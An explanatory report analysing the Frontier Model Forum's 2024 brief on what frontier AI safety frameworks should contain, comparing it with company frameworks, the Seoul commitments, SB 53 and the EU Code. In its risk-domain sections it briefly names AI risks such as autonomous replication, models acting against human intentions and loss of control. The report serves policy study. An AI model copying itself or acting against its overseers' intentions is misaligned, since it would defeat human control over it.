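# The Frontier Model Forum's Issue Brief "Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" (2024)

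## What is the brief, and why did the Frontier Model Forum write it?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives guidance on what an AI company should put into its safety framework. A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer sets out how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, published the brief on 8 November 2024, according to its *Publications* list. It was the fifth in a series of issue briefs that began a year earlier with one on red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points). In fewer than 2,000 words, including footnotes, the brief covers five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance.

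The brief "reflects a preliminary consensus among member firms", which were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum acknowledges that other, equally effective approaches may emerge. The brief also appears as *Components of Safety Frameworks* in the publications list and as *Components of Frontier AI Frameworks* in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

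### How a safety framework works

The brief, like most policy documents since 2023, uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the frameworks as company policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks from such models. A safety framework differs from a statement of good intentions because it commits the company to having named safeguards in place if a model reaches a named capability.

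For biological weapons, for example, a company first works out how a model could contribute to an attack. It then sets a threshold, which is an ability that would make a real difference, such as guiding someone with no laboratory training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. It commits to testing for that ability on a set schedule, and states in advance what protections a model that crosses the threshold will need. These might include tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers someone would have to steal to run a copy) and filters that stop users from getting the model to use the ability. The company releases models below the threshold with ordinary protections, but holds back models above it until the stronger protections work.

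Writing these if-then commitments down early means the company decides what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished product and a launch date. People who disagree about when or whether dangerous models will arrive can also sign the same document, because the expensive measures start only when a test comes back positive. But those measures never take effect if the threshold is vague or the test misses an ability that the model has.

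In the brief, the Forum cites early thinking on frontier AI safety frameworks by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three of the Forum's members had done so by the time of the brief.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and each level has its own security and deployment requirements. Anthropic has revised the policy many times, and the copy in METR's *Published company policies* is version 3.1.

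OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that still scored high after safeguards, and to stop developing one that still scored critical.

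Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions, and relies on early-warning tests designed to detect when a model is approaching one. Its commitments about how to respond were looser than those in the other two frameworks. Google promised to draw up a response plan only after a warning test came back positive, and it aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025.

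The three documents had the same basic structure but differed in how strictly they bound each company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024, compared them and found that all three companies intended to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing, to test during training as well as before and after deployment, and to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The brief refers readers to this comparison for examples.

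### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, which appeared on Google's blog as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they gave it four objectives. One of these, supporting applications that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection, has since dropped out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now has three mandates:

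- to identify best practices and support the development of standards
- to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security
- to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information

The brief falls under the first of these. The Forum has pursued the second mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million for outside research from the Forum's founding members and several philanthropies. Work on information-sharing took longer to produce a result. In March 2025, after the brief came out, the member firms signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

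Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. To join, they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. The Forum's *Membership* page lists fuller criteria under three headings: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a willingness to contribute. To meet the safety criteria, a member must publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of its models, and must have review processes that could delay or suspend a deployment. Contributing includes helping to fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The Forum has also relaxed its definition of a frontier model. At the launch, this was a model that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, which, read strictly, would exclude every model already on the market. For membership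 purposes, it is now a model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

The member companies control the Forum. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, as republished by Siviq, a website that hosts non-profit filings. The annual report lists a board of six, one from each company, and four have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The founders had promised an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance includes an executive director, Chris Meserole, and the board of member representatives, but no advisory board.

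The Forum's money also comes from its member companies. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 shows that membership dues supplied all but about $1,100 of its first year's income. The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million for 2025. Meserole took up the post in October 2023, and the Forum hired its first employee in March 2024, eight months before the brief came out, so much of the expertise behind its publications had to come from the member companies. On its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, the Forum acknowledges that the project that produced the brief "draws heavily" on member firms as well as on outside experts.

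It is disputed whether this makes the Forum a lobby. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be ...*, described a trade organization that meant to craft regulations for its own technology, and suggested that the AI industry might now have its first real lobby. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the legal form that American trade associations use, but it says it does not lobby. A brief like this one can still shape policy without lobbying, since officials who want to know what a good framework looks like will find few other places where the developers have agreed on an answer. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that these three founders of the Forum intend to set up a separate self-regulatory body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

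### The Seoul deadline

The Forum wrote the brief when it did because its members had a deadline to publish safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary pledges. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) commits each signatory to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, due to be held in Paris in February 2025.

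All six Forum members signed, as did three other American companies (IBM, Inflection AI and xAI). TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the remaining seven as Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025, according to METR.

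The commitments consist of eight pledges under three outcomes. Five are meant to ensure that companies effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. One is meant to make companies accountable for developing and deploying those models safely. The last two concern transparency towards outsiders, including governments. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline and assign no one to check whether a framework is adequate.

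The Seoul pledges describe what a company should do about risk, but companies can meet them with very different documents. In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update that listed "what should a coherent safety framework entail?" among the field's open questions. The Forum noted that all its members had signed the pledges and were due to produce frameworks before the Paris summit. It also announced a workstream to develop and publish "shared understandings around common elements". The brief followed ten weeks later, about three months before the summit. In the footnotes, the Forum linked each of the brief's five components to the Seoul pledges, so that companies could see which pledge each component was meant to satisfy.

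### Three frameworks among six members

The Forum had little experience to draw on. It concedes in the brief that "only a handful of firms" had published a framework, and the first footnote gives four examples, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, does not belong to the Forum and was not among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul. That leaves three of the Forum's six member firms with a published framework.

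The dates of the other three companies' frameworks confirm the count. Meta (2025) put its Frontier AI Framework into effect on 3 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also dates from February 2025, and Microsoft says in the opening paragraph that the document stems from its promise at Seoul. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is harder to date exactly. METR (2025) listed it among twelve published policies that March, just after Microsoft's, and the list seems to run roughly in order of publication. None of the three is among the examples in the Forum's footnote.

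These companies did have safety policies of an older kind. In 2023 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the other large developers submitted statements at the UK government's request. Microsoft (2023) described nine areas of practice and, for the frontier models it offered to customers, also referred readers to OpenAI's submission. This made sense while Microsoft mostly deployed models that OpenAI had built, but it meant that one of the firms behind the "consensus" had, a year earlier, relied on another member's account of how to handle frontier models.

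The "consensus" therefore included three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that already used the structure and whose own documents the Forum had partly derived it from, and three others, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, that would have to fill it in by February. A company with three months to write its first framework has good reason to want an outline from those who have already written one. But the agreement is weak evidence that the outline is the right one, because the six companies had not each tried their own approach and reached the same result. The brief's generalisations about "all existing safety frameworks" are based on a handful of documents, the oldest of which was fourteen months old.

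The frameworks also hadn't been tested much. Each one centers on what happens when a model reaches a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, and no Forum member had yet announced that a model had reached one. Anthropic first applied the stricter protections of its third safety level in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, six months after the brief appeared.

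## What does the brief say a safety framework should contain?

The Forum describes the five components in the body of the brief and lists them again in a table at the end, and the two versions sometimes differ. It uses "should" for what it expects of every framework, "should consider" for what a company is expected to think about but can decide against, and "may" for what a company can leave out. On several points, the Forum asks for less than the pledges that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in Seoul.

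The brief is not binding, and a company is still committed to any pledge it signed at Seoul, even one the brief omits. But a company that drafts its first framework from the brief could easily overlook anything the Forum left out.

### Risk identification

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a framework should identify and analyse risks in two domains, CBRN weapons and cyber attacks. The company should also explain how it will assess those risks accurately. One way is threat modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm, with help from experts in each domain.

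The Forum maps this component to Seoul pledge I, under which companies assess risks throughout a model's life. Unlike the pledge, the brief names specific risk domains. It is less specific about evidence, because it omits the pledge's call for companies to consider the context in which they deploy a model and, as appropriate, the results of evaluations by independent testers and governments.

The Forum is cautious about adding further domains. It mentions "systems with increasingly autonomous capabilities" as a candidate but sees no broad consensus yet. However, all three member frameworks already covered autonomy in some form. METR's November 2024 comparison lists automated AI research and autonomous replication (a model copying itself to new servers and earning the money to keep running) among the threats in each. The table below compares the versions in force that autumn: Anthropic's *Responsible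 Scaling Policy* (2024), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Left to future versions |
| Cyber attacks | Under assessment, no threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
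| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Autonomous replication | Checkpoint that prompts more testing | Threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion | Under study, no threshold | Threshold | Not covered |

Only biological weapons and automated AI research had a threshold in all three frameworks. By that measure, there was a stronger case for requiring frameworks to cover automated AI research than cyber attacks. The companies had also described it in some detail. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or to achieve two years of average AI progress in one. Google DeepMind gave the example of a model that made algorithms improve three times as fast.

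The Forum's statement makes more sense as a description of its members. For example, Meta's framework, published three months after the brief, covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to METR. Three weeks before the brief came out, Anthropic also stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.

### Thresholds

A framework should define clear thresholds for when a model needs heightened safeguards and when its risks would be unacceptable without them. It should also explain why the company chose those thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds current best practice, but it says companies may also define thresholds by the likelihood or severity of harm. It maps this component to pledge II.

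Capability serves as a proxy for risk because the danger depends first on what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which the Forum cites, gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could also help terrorists develop toxins. A developer can test for that ability before release, but it is much harder to work out how many people would misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society could defend itself.

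Those other factors can change the risk a great deal, even when the model's capability stays the same. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of carrying out a successful attack from 1% to 2%. If ten groups try each year, the model adds one successful attack per decade on average. If a hundred groups try, it adds one every year.

A risk threshold would set a limit on the harm itself. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on how far a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

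Risk thresholds would let a company compare biological and cyber risks in the same units and spend its safety budget accordingly. They would also make it harder for the company to decide, after seeing test results, that the risk is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a risk threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

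All three member frameworks used capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds risk levels, but Koessler and colleagues classify them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do. For biological weapons, the three companies drew similar lines:

- Anthropic: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain or deploy a weapon.
- OpenAI, at the "high" level: the model helps an expert develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a known one.
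- Google DeepMind: the model significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, or an expert to develop new ones.

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully" leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic tried to make its threshold more precise by comparing what an attacker with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model to what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept its detailed list of worrying capabilities confidential, but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Forum.

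The Forum asks for "clear" thresholds but leaves out several details of pledge II that would help make them clear. Under the pledge, companies should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, and monitor how close a model is to a threshold. On the last point, the Forum asks only how a company will tell that a model has "met or surpassed" a threshold.

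It is odd that the brief leaves out monitoring how close a model is to a threshold, because existing frameworks already provided for it. Google DeepMind built its testing around early warnings, Anthropic required evidence that a model was still well below each threshold, and OpenAI promised to forecast when risks would rise. A company that learns only afterward that a model has crossed a threshold may need months to build the safeguards it should already have.

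The Forum also softens the Seoul pledge on outside input. Companies agreed at Seoul that they should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate. In the brief, the Forum asks companies to disclose, "as appropriate", how they received such input. A footnote attributes the Seoul wording to pledge I, but it comes from pledge II. The Forum returned to thresholds in two publications in 2025.

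### Assessment

The third component covers testing, and the Frontier Model Forum maps it to pledges I and II. A framework should describe how the company will determine whether a model has reached a threshold, including its planned approach to safety evaluations. It should also state how often the company will test and when, for example before deployment or during training. It may give reasons for that schedule.

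As examples of frequency, the Forum suggests an assessment at every 2x, 4x or 6x "increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions". If the chosen measure grows by a factor of *G* and the company tests each time it grows by a factor of *k*, the number of tests is log *G* / log *k*, rounded down. Take a 64-fold increase as an illustration:

- At every 2x, the company runs six tests, because 2⁶ = 64.
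- At every 4x, it runs three, because 4³ = 64.
- At every 6x, it runs two, at 6-fold and 36-fold growth. The next would come at 216-fold.

It is unclear what 64-fold growth would mean, because the Forum writes of "capabilities", which have no agreed unit. A model that goes from 45% to 90% on a biology exam has doubled its score, but it could be ten times as useful to someone building a weapon, or no more useful than before.

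The same numbers appear in the three member frameworks, but there they apply to "effective compute," which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. In METR's excerpts, OpenAI tests whenever effective compute more than doubles, Anthropic tests at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aims to test at every sixfold increase. A fourfold increase means that a model performs as well as the earlier one would have with four times the computing power in training. A company could achieve this by doubling both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms.

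Anthropic calls measuring effective compute an open research question, but a company can at least try to estimate it. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, counting improvements made after the main training run. At that rate, a 64-fold increase would take about fourteen months. Nobody can make a similar estimate for "capabilities", so two companies could both promise to test at every fourfold increase in capabilities and mean different things.

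Fine-tuning and better prompting improve models after training, so Anthropic also required a new round of tests after six months of such improvements, and Google DeepMind aimed for one every three months. Anthropic had used a three-month interval too, but lengthened it because teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. The Forum gives no example of a calendar-based schedule.

It also says little about how hard testers should try to bring out a model's capabilities. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can do badly on a test and still have the dangerous knowledge, which a clever prompt may later bring out. So Anthropic tested versions without safety training, and OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for the type of misuse in question. The brief calls for "pre-mitigation" assessments in its table, which partly addresses this problem. For more on evaluations, the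 Forum refers readers to its separate brief of July 2024.

The brief also says companies should consider committing to publish information about their assessments, as appropriate, taking care not to reveal anything dangerous or spoil future tests. Pledge VII is firmer, because it commits companies to public transparency unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It also provides for sharing details they cannot publish with trusted actors, including home governments. The brief does not include this private sharing, although Anthropic had promised to notify the American government if a model needed stronger protections.

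### Mitigation and the pause commitment

A framework should describe the safeguards the company plans to apply at each threshold, "to the extent possible while maintaining the effectiveness and integrity of such measures". The caveat makes sense because a detailed account of a security system helps anyone who wants to break into it. The Frontier Model Forum gives as examples security that prevents theft of a model and measures against misuse of a deployed model. The company should also explain how it will keep checking that its safeguards are adequate, and it may add criteria for deciding when a model is safe to train or deploy again. This component corresponds to pledges III, IV and V.

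The existing frameworks varied in how well they matched safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic required any model that crossed the CBRN threshold to meet its third safety level. Security at that level had to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. OpenAI required tighter security for any model that scored high before safeguards, and listed possible measures. Google DeepMind defined five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but had not yet matched these to thresholds.

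What should a company do if a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready? The Seoul commitments and the brief contain three different answers:

- Under Seoul pledge IV, companies commit, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.
- In the text of the brief, they commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until they have developed effective safeguards.
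- In the brief's table, they commit to "pause development or deployment to the public" if the risks remain too high after mitigation.

Pledge IV rules out both development and deployment. The text of the brief mentions restricting them only as an example of appropriate action, and a restriction can be partial. The table uses a stronger verb but joins development and deployment with "or", so a company could stop releasing a model and continue to train it.

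Both of the brief's versions also leave open whether a developer may use a model internally when it lacks adequate safeguards. If such a model could automate much of AI research, the developer could withhold it from customers while its own engineers used it every day to build a successor. Withholding a model from the public does a lot to prevent its use in a biological attack, provided nobody steals the weights. It does much less to reduce the risks of automated AI research, because the developer's own staff would be the most important users. Pledge IV is not limited to public deployment, but the Seoul text does not define "deploy", so a company could argue that internal use falls outside the pledge.

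Two member frameworks addressed internal use more explicitly. Anthropic's deployment standards applied to employees as well as customers. Google DeepMind's higher deployment levels included some protection against misuse by insiders, such as automated monitoring of large internal deployments. OpenAI would have stopped development only at the critical level, so its staff could have kept working with a model rated high.

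The Forum says that a commitment of this kind is "present in all existing safety frameworks". This is true only because the term "appropriate action" is so broad. Anthropic said it would first try interim measures that gave the same level of protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Google DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", which could mean designing a more precise test. These commitments date from autumn 2024, and companies have since rewritten many of them. Anthropic alone had issued seven further versions of its policy by July 2026.

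### Governance

The last component corresponds to pledges VI, VII and VIII, and it is the one where the Frontier Model Forum asks for least. It covers four matters:

- Compliance: a framework may list the company's commitments on following it internally, "to the extent feasible" and if other governance documents do not cover them.
- Oversight: it should specify internal and external oversight mechanisms, "as appropriate".
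- Updates: it should set out a process for revising the framework, "as appropriate", which may include any special approvals. The company should also consider saying when it will publish important changes.
- Outside involvement: it should indicate how external actors helped to develop the framework, "if applicable".

Each of these has a qualifier, and the effect is clearest with oversight. The words "as appropriate" let a company decide that external oversight is not appropriate, without giving a reason or even mentioning the decision. Otherwise, a framework that named no external overseer would fall short of the brief. A reader who finds nothing about oversight cannot tell whether the company rejected the idea or never considered it. The caveat about describing safeguards is better because it at least includes a reason for holding something back.

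The eight earlier Seoul pledges also hedge, using the phrase "as appropriate" four times. But pledge VI commits companies, without that qualifier, to develop and continuously review their internal accountability arrangements and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. The Forum's brief makes compliance measures optional in its text but lists them in its table as an ordinary part of a framework, and it mentions resources in neither place.

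The Forum also narrows pledge VIII, in which companies agreed at Seoul to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. The Forum quotes most of this pledge in a footnote but asks only about outsiders' role in developing the framework. A company could meet that request by reporting that it consulted outside experts while drafting, even if it never let anyone check whether it kept its promises. The Forum may address outside checks on adherence in a future brief.

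Two members had already gone further than the brief. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and it planned to have outsiders review roughly once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. Its board had to approve changes to the policy. OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group, let its board reverse management's decisions, and promised independent audits of its test results. Google DeepMind's framework had no section on governance. The company said it would review the document periodically and was still exploring how to involve outsiders. The qualifiers in the brief would allow a framework to include no more than that on governance.

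## Did the brief become a template for later frameworks and laws?

Later frameworks and laws mostly share the brief's structure, but there is little evidence that they got it from the brief. The Forum had written down what three of its members already did and what all six had promised at Seoul, so later documents would probably look much the same if it had published nothing. The Forum's own publications cite the brief repeatedly. Stronger evidence of influence would be an outside framework or law that copied something found in the brief but not in its sources.

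### The Forum's follow-up publications

On 22 April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum introduced a series of technical reports on putting frameworks into practice, and it listed the same five components as the brief, in the same order. In a footnote, the Forum cited the brief, METR's comparison and a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, and said that companies increasingly agree on the structure of a framework but still vary a lot in how they apply it. The Forum also became a little firmer on governance. The brief called for external oversight "as appropriate", while the introduction lists third-party assessments as a typical part of a framework.

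The first report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), came out the same day and expands on the brief's thin account of testing. A developer can start by comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, that may be enough. If it doesn't, testers look at bottlenecks, the abilities that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as laboratory skill. When no bottleneck remains, testers can simulate part of an attack by having novices attempt the main steps with and without the model, then measuring how much it raises their success rate. The report also discusses early-warning indicators and how to tell a model that can't answer from one that refuses to, which the brief largely passed over.

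The Forum had also promised a closer look at thresholds. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) outlined the different types of threshold, but it came out on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit and too late to be much help to members with a framework due. In May, its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology.

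The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) covers thresholds most fully. It splits them into two stages. A model crosses an "enabling" threshold when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without more safeguards. The company then applies those safeguards and checks the model against a second threshold, which determines whether the company may train the model further or release it. The brief had made criteria for that decision optional.

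The June report also discusses what a company should compare its model with, which the brief doesn't mention. The company can use a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of 2023, or count only the risk that its model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline is hard to keep if competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards, but a baseline that shifts with each release allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten models come out in turn, and each makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, every developer can truthfully report a small increase even though the attacker's chance has grown about 2.6-fold (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59).

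By June 2025 the Forum saw a consensus emerging on a third risk domain, "advanced autonomous behavior", which includes models that act against human intentions and models that automate AI research. The consensus was loose, since the Forum said only that each member's framework covered at least two of the three domains.

Where the brief gave two broad examples of mitigation, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes five kinds:

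- limiting what a model knows or can do
- training it to refuse dangerous requests and behave well when it acts on its own
- detecting and blocking misuse
- controlling who can use it and what it can connect to
- helping governments and others to defend themselves

The Forum acknowledges that these measures have weaknesses. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a user may be able to put the knowledge back through a prompt or further training.

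The fourth report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), describes how outsiders can check the developer's own tests, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. This partly fulfils the brief's promise to describe how third parties might assess whether a company follows its framework. An assessor can confirm that tests meet the company's internal requirements, but the report excludes broader auditing.

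Internal governance remains the least developed of the brief's five components. The brief said that future briefs might describe "internal processes for ensuring adherence to safety frameworks". By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, but none had a title about those processes. The closest was a May 2026 brief on information sharing and incident response.

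The fifth report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), is the first on a single domain. The Forum finds that members' thresholds have converged on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. The details still differ. Amazon's threshold concerns help for a "moderately skilled actor" with undergraduate-level knowledge, while one of Meta's is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. The Forum had asked for "clear" thresholds fifteen months earlier, but it concedes that companies still have no agreed meaning for "significant" help, which makes their thresholds hard to compare.

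### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Twelve developers had published frameworks by April 2025, according to the Forum. At least four of them had done so before the brief, so it could have shaped the first versions of at most eight frameworks. If it shaped any, it most likely shaped those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These companies were part of the consensus behind the brief and then had three months to produce a framework.

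All three frameworks identify severe risks, set thresholds, and require the company to check whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. But none has the same risk domains as the brief:

- Amazon covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research.
- Microsoft covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy.
- Meta covers cyber attacks and only the chemical and biological part of CBRN.

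Amazon and Microsoft went beyond the brief's minimum, and Meta fell short of it. Meta also departed from what the Forum had called current best practice on thresholds by starting from catastrophic outcomes and working back to the capabilities that would make them possible.

The three frameworks also share a feature that is missing from the brief. According to the Frontier Model Forum, all of them judge a model by what it adds to existing tools. Amazon looks for "material" uplift beyond public research and tools, Microsoft for "marginal capability uplift", and Meta for outcomes that are "net new". The companies evidently converged on this through channels other than the brief. They could have picked it up from each other, from the wider debate, or from discussions inside the Forum that never reached the brief.

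The companies could also have influenced the brief. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had promised in May 2024 to write frameworks, and they may well have been drafting them when the Forum asked its members what a framework should contain. In that case the brief would resemble their frameworks because it summarised their plans.

The Forum does not claim that its brief became a template for later frameworks. In its June 2025 account of how frameworks emerged, it names Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the Seoul commitments, but not its own brief. In the cyber report it again attributes the core components to Seoul, although it links to the brief. Microsoft also opens its framework by referring to its promise at Seoul. A trade body has good reason to mention its own successes, so the Forum's omission is some evidence that the brief was not a template.

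### Older versions of the list

Two months before the brief, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) listed four typical components of safety frameworks: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. The Forum's list is almost identical, but it makes thresholds a fifth component instead of part of risk identification. The Forum may have borrowed from this paper. The brief cites an earlier paper by Schuett and Anderljung, so the Forum knew some of their work.

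But the four components are older than either document. Alaga and colleagues point out that they also appear in ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind, and in ISO/IEC 23894, which covers AI. Anyone who manages a hazard has to find it, measure it, reduce it and put somebody in charge, so two groups could easily produce this list independently.

A threshold that triggers a response decided in advance is more distinctive, and METR was early to propose it. In September 2023 it proposed that a framework should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The British government recommended seven practices that autumn, and the Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. With METR's comparison of August 2024 and the grading rubric, at least five lists had been published before the Forum's.

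Others continued to publish accounts of the components of safety frameworks after the brief. In early 2025, Buhl, Bucknell and Masterson of the UK AI Security Institute published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which draws on companies, governments and researchers. They group the components into three areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The number of components in such accounts depends mostly on whether an author gives thresholds and assessment their own headings.

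A shared structure is also little evidence of a framework's quality. Alaga and colleagues propose grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, backed by 21 indicators. Two of the criteria are "credibility", which is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and "compliance", which is how likely the company is to follow it. A document could contain all five of the Forum's components and still get an F on both. The researchers admit that grading would involve a lot of judgement, since many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. They also expected that governments might one day write safety frameworks into regulation and would then need a way to judge them.

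### California and the European Union

Within a year of the brief's publication, safety frameworks were part of an EU code of practice and a California law. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter, for developers of the most capable models, begins with a commitment to write a framework. In September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires developers of the largest models, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework and comply with it.

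| Component in the brief | SB 53 | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Covers incidents with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, involving CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyber attacks or serious crimes, or loss of control | Covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus a search for other risks |
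| Thresholds | Developer chooses and describes its own | Developer sets measurable risk tiers |
| Assessment | Developer describes its approach, including its use of third parties and the risks of internal use | Developer tests throughout a model's life, with independent evaluators unless an exception applies |
| Mitigation | Developer describes its safeguards and the security of its model weights; no duty to pause | Developer goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable |
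| Governance | Internal governance practices, yearly review, incident reports to the state | Assigned responsibilities and resources, incident and model reports to the EU's AI Office |

All five components appear in both columns, but both texts are firmer than the brief where the Forum was most cautious. They require every developer to address the risk of loss of control and to have internal governance. SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its models, while the brief doesn't specify whether its pause commitment applies to that use.

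The dates are evidence against the brief as a source. The first draft of the EU Code came out on 14 November 2024, six days after the brief, and already had sections on risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. In August 2024, the California legislature had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, but the governor vetoed it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, trace the approach of SB 53 to a later state-commissioned report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

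SB 53 has been a more visible template than the brief. The law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), counted three states with framework statutes by August 2026 and wants Congress to set minimum federal standards for published frameworks.

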